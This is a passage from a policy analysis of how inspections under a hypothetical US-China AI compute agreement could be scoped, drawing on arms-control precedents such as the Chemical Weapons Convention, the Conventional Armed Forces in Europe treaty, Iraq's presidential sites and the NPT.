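Neither the American protocol nor India's plan was meant to limit the weapons of the state that made it. Powell wrote that the protocol contained no arms control undertakings, and India's plan said it was not intended to constrain the strategic program. The IAEA's visits to American reactors could therefore serve their purpose even if inspectors could not detect American cheating. Under an agreement to limit American and Chinese training runs, inspectors would have to be able to detect cheating by either country, so these exclusions are poor precedents. Treaties that directly limited armed forces gave inspectors more access to military land.

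### How much ground one inspection can cover

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which Russia left in 2023, limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons. Its *Protocol on Inspection*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed a challenge inspection to cover up to 65 square kilometers, with no two points more than 16 kilometers apart. Inspectors could spend at most 24 hours in the area. The inspected state could name "sensitive points" within the area, where its escorts could delay, limit or refuse access.

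The state could refuse the whole inspection, but it had to answer within two hours. If it refused, it had to give the other side "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no weapons limited by the treaty, according to *Section VIII. Challenge Inspection Within Specified Areas*, also published by the Federation of American Scientists. A refusal did not count against the inspection quota, so the inspectors could immediately name another area.

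The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, allows a much larger area. The text published by CTBTO (2023), the organization preparing to carry out the treaty, sets a maximum of 1,000 square kilometers, a little less than the area of Hong Kong. The area must be continuous and no more than 50 kilometers across in any direction. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspections*, these rules prevent a government from using one inspection to visit several separate places, or from requesting a strip one kilometer wide and a thousand long. An area 50 kilometers long could average at most 20 kilometers in width.

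Inspectors looking for an underground nuclear test need a large search area because seismic stations locate the explosion only approximately. A satellite can locate a data center to within a few meters, so an AI inspection prompted by one suspicious building needs a much smaller area. A wide area would be useful mainly when the evidence was vague, such as unexplained electricity demand across a district. Around Ashburn, Virginia, an area of 1,000 square kilometers would include many data centers, most of them irrelevant to the suspicion.

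The test-ban treaty also lets the inspected state close part of the inspection area. It can declare restricted-access sites of up to 4 square kilometers each and 50 square kilometers in total, which is 5 percent of the largest permitted inspection area. Inspectors can place equipment right up to the edge of these sites and look at the open ground inside. If they show convincingly that they cannot do their work from outside, some of them may enter for specific tasks, although the state makes the final decision on access.

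An allowance of five percent, though modest for a nuclear test area, could hide a great deal of computing. Stargate UAE, a campus planned in the Emirates, would cover 10 square miles, or about 26 square kilometers. Seven restricted-access sites could close nearly all of it, using just over half the allowance. An AI agreement would do better to limit closed areas by the number of chips or megawatts inside them.

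The test-ban treaty's waiting times would not suit AI either. Inspectors normally cannot enter buildings until the treaty's Executive Council approves continuing the inspection. Until then, for up to 25 days, they rely on methods such as photography, radiation measurements and soil samples. An underground explosion leaves a cavity and radioactive traces that inspectors can still find weeks later. Inspectors who spent 25 days outside a data center would learn little about its computations, and a 90-day training run could be more than a quarter finished by the time they got in.

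The test-ban rules offer a way to handle the military base that state A leases inside state B. State A is responsible for the inspection, and state B has to help. If state B never joined the treaty, state A must do everything necessary to obtain its consent. But according to the American analysis, the negotiators generally understood this duty to cover government facilities and not land owned by private companies. An AI agreement would have to extend it to company property, since companies own most of the large data centers abroad.

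### From first notice to entry under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no maximum area for a challenge inspection, and the suspected state has no right to refuse one. It can only negotiate the perimeter and what inspectors see inside. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the procedure hour by hour.

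The state requesting the inspection draws a requested perimeter, which must run at least 10 meters outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. It can accept the requested perimeter as final or propose an alternative within 24 hours of their arrival.

The alternative perimeter must contain the whole requested perimeter and should stay close to it. A government can therefore hold inspectors farther back for a while, but it cannot redraw the perimeter to exclude a building. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the alternative becomes the final perimeter, but the inspectors keep their right of access to the area they originally requested.

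| Latest time, counted from the inspectors' arrival in the country | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The inspected state learns the location |
| 12 hours after | It starts recording vehicles that leave the requested perimeter |
| 24 hours after | It accepts the requested perimeter or proposes an alternative |
| 36 hours after | The inspectors reach the final or alternative perimeter |
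| 108 hours after | The inspectors get access inside the requested perimeter |

With the minimum notice, a state can have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees. Inspectors can enter declared facilities much sooner because the perimeter is already on record. They must reach the site within 24 hours of landing, and for most declared sites the talks before entry may take no more than three hours.

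Inside the perimeter, the two sides negotiate managed access. The inspected state can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or have inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random. In exceptional cases it can admit a single inspector to part of the site. It may not use national security as an excuse to conceal a violation, and it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion. The American nuclear exclusion requires no such demonstration.

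Nobody knows how well this would work against a government determined to cheat. According to the Arms Control Association's paper, no party had requested a challenge inspection by the mid-2000s, and none appears to have done so since.

For AI chips, the weakest point is the first day. The inspected state can know the location for 24 hours before it has to record any traffic, and it may keep the records itself until the inspectors reach the perimeter. Removing 10,000 H100s in a day would be difficult, but the state could easily remove a few hundred. The inspectors also have no right to search people leaving on foot or in private cars, any of whom could carry a trained model on a few storage drives.

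A five-day wait for access is far too long if inspectors want to know what the chips were computing, because an operator could stop a forbidden run, delete its files and show the inspectors permitted work. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, wrote in a UNIDIR (1999) collection on inspections that a visit can confirm only that nothing irregular appears to be happening at one place at one time. Logging off computers during a chemical weapons inspection protects unrelated secrets, but at a data center it would hide what the inspectors had come to check. An AI agreement that borrowed the chemical weapons procedure would also need regular cryptographic commitments from operators, as a zonal scheme would.

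### The size of Iraq's presidential sites

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to let inspectors look for banned weapons anywhere in the country. In late 1997 Iraq declared a group of "presidential sites" off limits. Diamond and Leklem, in *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites*, describe a three-month standoff that nearly ended in an American-led attack.

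The two sides disagreed about how much land was at stake as well as about who could enter it. On 17 February 1998, President Bill Clinton said that one of the sites was about the size of Washington, D.C., or 40,000 acres (about 160 square kilometers). That same month, the UN sent a technical mission to measure the sites. Its members traveled by helicopter, by car and on foot, and took more than 523 photographs (United Nations 1998). The United Nations (1998) survey found that all eight sites together covered about 31.5 square kilometers, about a fifth of the area Clinton had given for one. The largest, Radwaniyah, covered 17.8 square kilometers, and artificial lakes made up about a third of the total area of the eight sites.

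Some confusion remained after the survey. The briefing gave the smallest site as 0.1 square kilometers, while the written report gave 0.8. The Federation of American Scientists later listed another site, Jabal Makhul, at 10 square miles, which is more than the survey's figure for the largest of the eight.

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, settled the dispute in a memorandum signed on 23 February. Its annex named the eight sites and took their perimeters from the survey (United Nations, 1998). The memorandum allowed inspectors to enter the sites only in a special group that included senior diplomats, and required them to respect Iraq's concerns about "national security, sovereignty and dignity". Elsewhere in Iraq the ordinary rules still applied. The agreement turned eight closed areas into areas with managed access, and because it fixed their boundaries,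 Iraq could not enlarge them when inspectors came near.

Annan's *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General* dates the first visits to 26 March to 2 April. By then Iraq had cleared the sites. The Federation of American Scientists describes largely empty buildings, with no documents or computers at any site outside Baghdad. Iraq and the inspectors soon disagreed over how long the right to return would last. In December the inspectors left Iraq just before American and British air strikes.

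An AI agreement could avoid part of this dispute by having surveyors measure military sites when it takes effect, before anyone has made an accusation. But a survey would not stop a government from emptying a building. More than a month passed between the agreement and the first visit, which would be long enough to remove even a large cluster.

### One campus with civilian and military users

In the earlier example of a cloud region with four linked buildings of 6,000 H100-equivalents each, the defense ministry rents part of the second building. If the ministry uses 1,000 chips, about 4 percent of the total, India's rule about strategic hubs could close all 24,000 to inspectors. The American exclusion might close only the ministry's chips, but the government could also decide that the building's network records were "associated" information and withhold those too.

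The chemical weapons procedure would leave much less hidden. If one security fence surrounds the campus, the requested perimeter has to follow it, and the inspectors can enter all four buildings. The ministry can cover its racks, but the government still has to show that they contain 1,000 chips and not 6,000. A power meter would be a fairly good way to do this, since 1,000 H100s with their servers and cooling draw about 1 megawatt and 6,000 draw about 6 megawatts.

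Sharing a network is a bigger problem than sharing a building. If the ministry's chips have fast links to the other 23,000, the ministry could use the whole cluster for a secret run at night. The cloud company could also send part of a forbidden civilian run through the covered racks. Cloud software often assigns jobs to whichever machines are free, so the set of "military" chips might change from day to day.

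Military and civilian computing often share suppliers. Since 2022 the US Defense Department has had a joint contract for cloud computing with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, although much of its most secret work runs in separate facilities. An agreement could require that separation everywhere, so that a government could keep military chips closed to inspectors only if the chips had their own room, power feed and network connection, each of which inspectors could measure from outside. Chips that shared fast links with a civilian cluster would count as part of that cluster. India's plan offers a small precedent, since the government offered to move one reactor's fuel core out of its main nuclear research center to give inspectors access to it.

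Separating military work from that of ordinary customers would cost money and reduce the flexibility that makes cloud computing attractive. It would also show foreign intelligence agencies which rooms the armed forces used. A government might prefer to hide its military work among thousands of ordinary customers, and that preference could be harder to overcome than the cost.

### Fewer visits and more instruments

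The power and network sensors that the MIRI draft and Baker and colleagues propose could replace some visits to a military site. A government that would never accept resident inspectors in a military data hall might allow one visit to count the chips and then let the sensors monitor the hall from its perimeter.

Those instruments would not have to read any classified data. Suppose the agreement limits a hall's outgoing connection to 10 megabits a second. The hall could then send about 100 gigabytes a day, which is ample for written reports. But a finished model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so sending it out would take almost three weeks. The hall also could not exchange data fast enough to join an ordinary large training run elsewhere. The limit would not stop the armed forces from using a forbidden model inside the hall or carrying it out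 on a drive.

Inspectors could use a power meter to estimate the maximum amount of computing at a site, but not to determine its purpose. A hall of 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of rated speed performs about 10²⁴ operations in a month, whether it is training a model or analyzing drone footage. Newer chips do more work with each watt, so a government could increase its capacity by replacing old chips, without using more electricity. Inspectors would still need to visit occasionally to check serial numbers.

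Automated monitoring creates a military risk of its own. A sudden rise in power use might warn a rival that an operation was about to begin. Instruments could hide such a rise by reporting only monthly totals, but a rival would then learn of a violation weeks later. The hall could also produce cryptographic commitments to its work, which would be opened only in a serious dispute, perhaps in the neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose. However, armed forces would probably be less willing than any other user to send their files there.

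### How large an exemption could be

The effect of a military exemption depends mostly on its size. The table assumes that a country has 2 million H100-equivalents and that its exempt chips work as one cluster at 40 percent of their rated speed.

| Share of chips exempt | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 700,000 | 10 hours | 4 days |
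| 10% | 200,000 | 35 hours | 15 days |
| 1% | 20,000 | 15 days | 5 months |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 5 months | 4 years |

The first row applies the share of thermal reactor capacity that India left uninspected. With that share closed to inspection, or even 10 percent, the agreement would restrict companies while letting the armed forces repeat the largest training runs of recent years in a couple of weeks. Companies and governments would also have a strong reason to label civilian projects as military. An exemption without a fixed limit would be worse, because the closed share could grow every year. India's government told legislators in 2006 that its plan would not constrain future nuclear facilities "in any way", whether civilian or military (Parliament of India, 2006).

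An agreement with an exemption of 0.1 percent could still be useful to rivals who mainly want to avoid surprises, especially if the exempt chips were in separate halls without fast links between them. A hall of 1,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP on its own. Neither the United States nor China publishes how many AI chips its armed forces use, so outsiders cannot tell whether 2,000 would be enough. Both countries would probably ask for more as they came to rely on AI for planning and intelligence.

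If MIRI's premise is right, any exemption that allowed unsupervised research would be unsafe, because a military laboratory could build superintelligence as easily as a company could. People who accept that premise would have to insist on inspecting military clusters too, and they would probably get no agreement unless both governments had come to share their fear.

For everyone else, the most practical compromise is probably a small, fixed exemption, with managed access to any military cluster above the limit. Inspectors would count the chips and check the connections, while the armed forces covered anything that would identify their work. Military secrecy does not rule this out, since European armies accepted inspections of declared bases under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, and the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors live beside missile plants.

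Keeping inspectors out can also harm a country's armed forces. In February 2003, Powell showed the UN Security Council pictures of what he said were decontamination vehicles at a presumed Iraqi chemical weapons plant. The Arms Control Association's paper says they were probably water trucks, which inspectors had already seen up close at the site. New cooling equipment beside a closed military data hall could lead to a similar mistake. That mistake could start a war under MIRI's draft, which lets either superpower veto an inspection but allows strikes on strong evidence.

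## Which parties gain from where the line is drawn

Most rules about scope affect countries unevenly. If every country could exempt 1 percent of its chips for military use, a country with 14 million chips could close 140,000 of them to inspectors, while one with 2 million could close only 20,000. Two governments can accept identical obligations but open very different shares of their computing, because one has bigger sites, keeps more chips abroad, or has more chips overall.

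An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. State A owns 100 units of computing, 70 at home and 30 in other countries, all in sites of 10 units. State B owns 30 units, 12 at home in scattered sites of 0.2 units and 18 abroad in sites of 2 units. Neither state has sites in the other, and the countries that host their foreign sites would admit inspectors if asked.

| Rule | Share inspected, A | Share inspected, B | Units left out, A | Units left out, B | Sites on the list, A | Sites on the list, B |
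|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two home territories | 70% | 40% | 30 | 18 | 7 | 60 |
| The two home territories, sites of at least 1 unit | 70% | 0% | 30 | 30 | 7 | 0 |
| Everything the two states own, sites of at least 1 unit | 100% | 60% | 0 | 12 | 10 | 9 |

If the territorial rule included a minimum site size, A and B would each have 30 uninspected units, so neither could run a larger secret project than the other. The rule would still look unfair to A, because inspectors would see most of A's computing and none of B's. Without the minimum, A would have 12 more uninspected units than B, while under the ownership rule B would have 12 more than A.

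Each government could therefore pick a measure that supports its complaint. A would cite the percentages. B would probably cite the number of uninspected units or the number of visits. Under the plain territorial rule, inspectors would have to visit 60 buildings in B to see 12 units, but only seven in A to see 70. If the purpose is to prevent a secret training run, the number of uninspected units is the most useful of these figures, though inspectors should also check whether fast links could join those units into one cluster.

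### Where the chips are and who owns them

Like A, the United States has far more computing power than its rival. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of AI computing power supplied since 2022 at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent, including chips China made itself. The estimate is based on customs records and production data, so it shows where chips went, not who owns them.

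When computing power is counted by owner, the American share is similar and the Chinese share is lower. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5 percent, but that figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

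Smuggling probably explains much of the gap between 5 and 10 percent. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. That implies China has around 2 million, or a tenth of the roughly 20 million in the world.

Renting raises the Chinese figure again. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, in China or over the internet, which is an eighth of the world's total. Its 90 percent range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The rented amount is very uncertain. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) considers about 670,000 H100-equivalents likely if press reports are accurate, but her upper bound is 9 million, and she cites a ChinaTalk simulation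 that gave about 1 million.

Negotiators could also choose different measures of computing. McCarthy (2026), in *Data centers use more power in the US*, reports that American facilities accounted for nearly 40 percent of the electricity that data centers of all kinds demanded in 2025. If each country had to accept visits in proportion to its share of the world's computing, American negotiators would have a reason to prefer electricity as the measure, and Chinese negotiators would prefer AI chips, adjusted for speed. Counting chips without that adjustment would raise China's share, because China received about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10 percent of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures.

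### Which rule would favor whom

The amount of American-run computing outside the United States is harder to establish. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries other than the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of the total by investment value. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American share of value was 56 percent. Chinese companies operated 5 percent of all projects by value, including sites inside China. That figure is probably too low because information about Chinese projects is scarce.

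These data end in the third quarter of 2024 and measure money, a crude proxy for computing, but they allow a rough estimate. If 28 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents are outside the United States, and American companies run 48 percent of those, they would run about 2.7 million abroad, or around 16 percent of all American-run computing.

A rule covering only American and Chinese territory would leave out those 2.7 million, along with perhaps 670,000 to 1 million that Chinese companies rent. The two groups overlap, since a Chinese company may rent from an American one. The United States would benefit from this rule because it would keep more computing beyond the inspectors' reach. It could also order its own cloud companies to report what their Chinese customers were doing, while China could not demand the same records.

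China would gain from a boundary that followed ownership. The rule would open American-run sites in dozens of countries to inspection but add few Chinese ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China. Chips a Chinese company rented from an American or Japanese provider would count as American or Japanese. If the rule followed the cloud customer instead, those rentals would count as Chinese, and the advantage would shift back to the United States.

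The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, rates a B200 at about 2.5 H100s, so the deal covers some 37,500 H100-equivalents, about fifty times the size at which the American rule of November 2026 requires a license. A regime could assign the chips to Japan, based on their location and owner, or to China, based on the customer. A regime that covered only American and Chinese territory would not inspect them.

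A high minimum size for covered data centers would also favor China. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world, according to Epoch AI. A minimum set at a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity would exempt Horinger. A minimum of 5,000 H100-equivalents would probably cover most of the important sites in both countries, so China's advantage would depend largely on how high the parties set the minimum.

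Host states would probably prefer a boundary that stops at the American and Chinese borders. They would avoid inspections, and companies that wanted to do the same might bring them more business. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the largest American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity on contracts lasting five to seven years. A worldwide territorial rule would end this advantage, but it would make each host a party with a say in how the rule worked. An ownership rule could bring inspectors to the same data centers under a bargain between Washington and Beijing.

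A host may have little power to resist such a bargain. Richardson and colleagues found 26 countries where American companies accounted for all the investment value that could be linked to an American or Chinese operator, and eight where Chinese companies did. A government that had paid for a data center to reduce its dependence on foreigners might find that a foreign government could still control its use. But the researchers could not identify any operator for 36 percent of the total value, so negotiators who wanted to base the regime's scope on ownership would first have to identify many of the owners.

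### How far east to inspect in 1957

Governments argued over similar advantages in Europe during the Cold War, when any inspection zone would cover more of one alliance's forces than the other's. In 1957 the United States, Britain, France, Canada and the Soviet Union discussed zones in which aircraft and ground teams would watch for preparations for a surprise attack. The Soviet Union proposed a European zone from the Greenwich meridian to 25° east. That zone would have covered West Germany and much of France, but only a strip of Soviet territory about 100 kilometers wide.

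NATO's military advisers wanted a line farther east. In *Disarmament*, a telegram he sent as NATO's secretary general, Spaak (1957) reported that they considered 35° east the minimum acceptable. That line is nearly 700 kilometers east of the Soviet one and passes about 160 kilometers west of Moscow. The advisers also wanted to include certain Soviet ports on the Black Sea.

The advisers worried about the method of inspection as well as its area. They thought that if both sides could take photographs from the air but not send ground teams, the Soviet Union would benefit more than NATO, because Soviet spies in the West could check whatever the pictures showed. Western governments had few spies who could do this in the Soviet Union. AI inspections could similarly favor a government that had far better sources among the other side's engineers.

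NATO's members also disagreed with one another. West Germany opposed mobile ground teams during the first phase, fearing they would lead to the near-demilitarization of its territory. Italy would accept flights over its peninsula only if the zone also included Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria, Yugoslavia and northern Albania. Each wanted the neighbors it feared to be as exposed as it was. Host states such as Malaysia and Singapore, which compete for data centers, could reasonably ask for the same treatment, since neither would want to be the only one with inspectors.

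In August the Western governments proposed a zone from 10° west to 60° east, as far as the Ural Mountains, linked to wider inspection of either North America and the Soviet Union or the Arctic. The Soviet Union rejected the package and the talks ended in September. Early in 1958 Harold Stassen, President Dwight Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, suggested a smaller first zone in Central Europe and the western Soviet Union, but the administration did not adopt it. Besides where to draw the line, the governments disagreed about nuclear tests and weapons production, so a better line might not have saved the talks.

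### Soviet troops next door, American troops across an ocean

From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna over reducing troops in Central Europe. The reduction area covered West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on NATO's side, and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the Warsaw Pact's. It excluded both Soviet and American territory, which favored the Soviet Union. Soviet soldiers withdrawn from East Germany would be a few hundred kilometers away, across Poland, and in a crisis could return by road and rail within days, while American soldiers would have to cross the Atlantic.

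The Warsaw Pact wanted both sides to make equal cuts, which would have preserved its lead in numbers and its advantage in distance. NATO wanted both sides to come down to the same ceiling. Under NATO's opening proposal of November 1973, the United States would have withdrawn 29,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union 68,000, along with 1,700 tanks. The two alliances also disagreed by more than 150,000 about how many troops the East had, and they could not calculate cuts without an agreed starting number. The talks ended without an agreement after more than fifteen years.

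For AI, how easily a party can resume its work matters more than how far away its chips are. Suppose a treaty requires each side to shut down some clusters at home but lets both keep chips in other countries. A company with a large site in Japan or Malaysia could move its work there over the internet in less than an hour, if it already controlled the machines. A company without a foreign site would have to build one. An equal cut at home would therefore disrupt the company with foreign sites much less.

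### What the Soviet Union moved behind the Urals

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe solved part of the Vienna problem by extending the zone of application from the Atlantic to the Urals. The zone included the European part of the Soviet Union, where reinforcements for Central Europe were stationed. It excluded American territory, so Soviet officials had grounds to complain that inspectors would visit their country and not the United States. They accepted the line anyway, partly because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West.

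The line also let the Soviet Union save equipment from destruction. Before the treaty was signed, it moved about 57,000 tanks, armored vehicles and artillery pieces east of the Urals, where the treaty's limits and inspections did not apply. More than 16,000 of them were tanks. This did not break the treaty, but Western governments had expected the Soviet Union to destroy much of that equipment. The Soviet Union also reassigned three motorized rifle divisions to the navy and claimed that this put their weapons outside the limits.

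Western governments delayed ratification until Moscow addressed both problems. In June 1991 it agreed to count the naval units' equipment and promised to destroy or convert 14,500 pieces of equipment east of the Urals by the end of 1995, only about a quarter of what it had moved. The promise was a political commitment outside the treaty, and inspectors had no general right to observe the destruction or conversion.

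A government expecting an AI agreement could do the same, shipping chips to a country outside the zone or transferring a civilian cluster to its defense ministry during negotiations. The Soviet example suggests that other parties can recover some of the loss before ratification, when they can still refuse the whole deal, though this would be much harder after the agreement took effect. The example also strengthens the argument for an early cutoff date.

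### Why the INF Treaty became worldwide

The proposed scope of the INF Treaty grew during negotiations from a European deal to a worldwide ban. The Soviet Union long wanted an agreement that covered missiles in and near Europe but not those in Soviet Asia. The United States objected that the main Soviet missile, the SS-20, was mobile, so trucks could bring it back west. Japan objected because Soviet missiles in Asia could reach it.

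At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe while letting each country keep 100 warheads elsewhere, the Soviet Union in Asia and the United States on its own territory. Each SS-20 missile carried three warheads, so the Soviet Union could have kept about 33 of them, along with the crews and workshops to support them. Inspectors would have had to keep count of a legal force that could be driven toward Europe. In July 1987 Gorbachev gave up the 100 warheads, and the treaty signed that December banned the missiles everywhere.

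The INF Treaty's worldwide ban protected Japan, which had not signed it, and simplified verification because one missile anywhere was a violation. Removing the geographic line did not make the cuts equal, since the Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The ban applied only to those two countries, so China was free to build missiles of the same range, which the Trump administration cited as one reason for leaving the treaty in 2019. Two powers that limited their own AI companies worldwide could face the same problem if a third country caught up.

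Few AI proposals could copy the simplicity of a total ban, since even MIRI's halt would leave existing models running.

### The flights over Kaliningrad

Governments can also disagree about a boundary long after they have drawn it. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, let its parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's entire territory, subject to quotas and a maximum distance for each flight. In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed region between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometers. Russia said that a Polish aircraft had disrupted civil air traffic by flying back and forth over the region, and that the limit was reasonable for such a small area.

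The United States said Russia's limit on flight distance over Kaliningrad violated the Open Skies Treaty, because it made it harder to photograph the whole region on one flight. It responded with its own restrictions, including a shorter distance for Russian flights over Hawaii. A technical question about distance had become a lasting accusation of noncompliance. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. The flight limit did not cause the withdrawals by itself, since Kaliningrad was one of several American complaints and relations were already very poor.

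The region is about 15,000 square kilometers, less than a thousandth of Russia, so a percentage of territory would be almost useless as a measure of the restriction's importance. An AI agreement that opened 99 percent of a country's land to inspection could still leave out its main computing district.

### More than 180 countries inspected, five exempt

Unlike the European treaties, which gave the main rivals broadly similar duties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty openly divides its members into two classes. Article III requires every country without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) have no such obligation. They have voluntarily opened some civilian facilities to the IAEA, and can choose which ones.

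Non-nuclear states with large civilian industries objected during the negotiations. West Germany, Italy and Japan were building reactors for sale and feared that inspectors would learn their designs while American and Soviet firms kept theirs private. The United States offered to accept inspections in response. The Western European states also kept their own regional inspectorate, Euratom, with the IAEA checking its work. Japan ratified only in 1976, after securing terms comparable to Euratom's.

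India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its leaders have long called the treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states discriminatory. After India's 1998 nuclear tests, its foreign policy adviser Jaswant Singh described the system as "nuclear apartheid." Brazil joined but has refused to sign an Additional Protocol. In its 2008 defense strategy, it said it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, which Article VI obliges them to pursue. More than 180 non-nuclear states have stayed in the treaty despite these complaints, so unequal duties can last a long time when members get something in return. But the complaints make each new inspection measure harder to negotiate.

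An AI regime for large clusters would reverse the usual burden of inspection, because the countries with the most computing would be inspected most. A country with no large cluster would not be inspected, and any complaint it had would be about the rules that keep it from building one, particularly if two countries could grant or refuse permission. MIRI's draft, with its council of two, most resembles the NPT in this respect. However, it would hold the United States and China to the same prohibition as other countries, while the NPT lets both keep nuclear weapons.

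### What excluded countries say about AI groupings

China's official complaint is about exclusion. VOA reported that when a journalist asked about the American-led supply-chain declaration of November, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said AI should benefit all humanity and China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines. Premier Li Qiang had similarly warned in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, and he proposed a world organization for cooperation on it. The State Department says Pax Silica, the initiative behind the declaration, was not meant to isolate any one country.

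China has an obvious interest in this argument, because the partners control much of the supply chain for the chips it struggles to buy. A two-power regime would be a harder test of China's position, because MIRI's draft would place it in the most exclusive grouping and give it a veto that Brazil and Nigeria lacked. Chinese officials have not said whether they would share that veto.

Countries with little computing power have made the broader complaint too. Of the 33 countries with AI chips in their cloud regions, only 24 had chips suited to training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body found that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. At a July 2025 meeting in Rio de Janeiro, leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for AI governance centered on the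 United Nations and for fair access to the technology for developing countries.

These statements show that many governments want a voice and access to computing, but not how those governments would vote on inspections, a question the BRICS statement left open. A country's view may also change with its position. India stayed out of the NPT because the treaty has two classes of member, but it signed the American-led declaration in November.

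Joining a leading group doesn't guarantee a state good treatment. The day after the State Department announced that Singapore had signed, BIS released the rule that requires licenses for advanced chips shipped there. A small state deciding whether to accept inspectors will want more than membership in return, and assured access to chips would be the most valuable offer.

### Equal numbers of visits

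An equal quota is the easiest remedy to negotiate because the parties don't have to agree on what a site is worth, and neither government has to explain to its legislature why the other side gets more inspections. The New START treaty of 2010 gave the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each. The Open Skies Treaty required the United States to accept up to 42 flights a year, and Russia and Belarus together to accept the same number.

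Quotas worked reasonably well for nuclear forces because the two countries had similar numbers of missiles and bases. They would work badly in the invented example. If A and B each accepted 18 visits a year under the plain territorial rule, inspectors could visit each of A's seven home sites at least twice. In B, they could visit only 18 of the 60 sites and see 3.6 units, or 12 percent of B's computing.

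The two states could instead agree to open equal shares. Opening 40 percent of each state's total would take four visits to A and 60 to B. B might object that it was receiving fifteen times as many visits for less than a third as much computing. B could reduce the visits by moving its chips into larger buildings, but it would have to pay for the move and would lose whatever protection it got from scattering them.

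### Giving something up elsewhere

The parties could also leave the line where it is and compensate the one that loses by it. Under the plain territorial rule, A has 30 uninspected units and B has 18. If A opened one of its foreign sites to inspection, it would have 20 uninspected units, and the gap would fall from 12 to 2. When a minimum size exempts all of B's home sites, B could accept a ceiling on its total units in small sites so that the exempt part could not grow.

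The Soviet promise about equipment beyond the Urals was compensation of this kind and had the same weakness. Such measures apply where inspectors have no general right to go, so the other side has to rely on satellites or special visits. Satellite images can show tanks rusting in a field, but they can't be used to count chips spread among 60 ordinary buildings, so verifying B's ceiling would also require import records and suppliers' reports.

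Governments also have to agree on when two different concessions are equal. At the Vienna talks, NATO never persuaded the Warsaw Pact that the Soviets should withdraw more forces because American forces would have to go back across the Atlantic. The United States might offer China more chips in return for inspections at sites that Chinese companies rent abroad. But it could stop the shipments later, while China could not take back what inspectors had learned. Delivering both concessions in stages would reduce this risk.

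### Redrawing the boundary on a schedule

A boundary that is fair when negotiators sign it may not stay fair for long. Banyan Hill, citing Epoch AI, reports that the United States received 60 to 63 percent of new AI computing each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Site sizes and the amount of foreign renting could change just as quickly. The parties could therefore agree to make new declarations regularly, perhaps every year, and recalculate how much the boundary leaves out on each side.

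The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe is a partly successful example. It limited the equipment that Moscow could keep in zones on Europe's northern and southern flanks. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia complained that these limits were too low, especially once it was at war in Chechnya. At a review conference the treaty had scheduled for 1996, the parties moved several Russian regions out of the flank zone. Russia stayed in the treaty for the time being, but neighbors near the flanks had to accept more Russian equipment nearby.

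A wider revision in 1999 never took effect because NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007. A scheduled review gives governments an occasion to change a boundary, but they still have to agree, and a country that benefits from the existing line can block the change or demand something in return.

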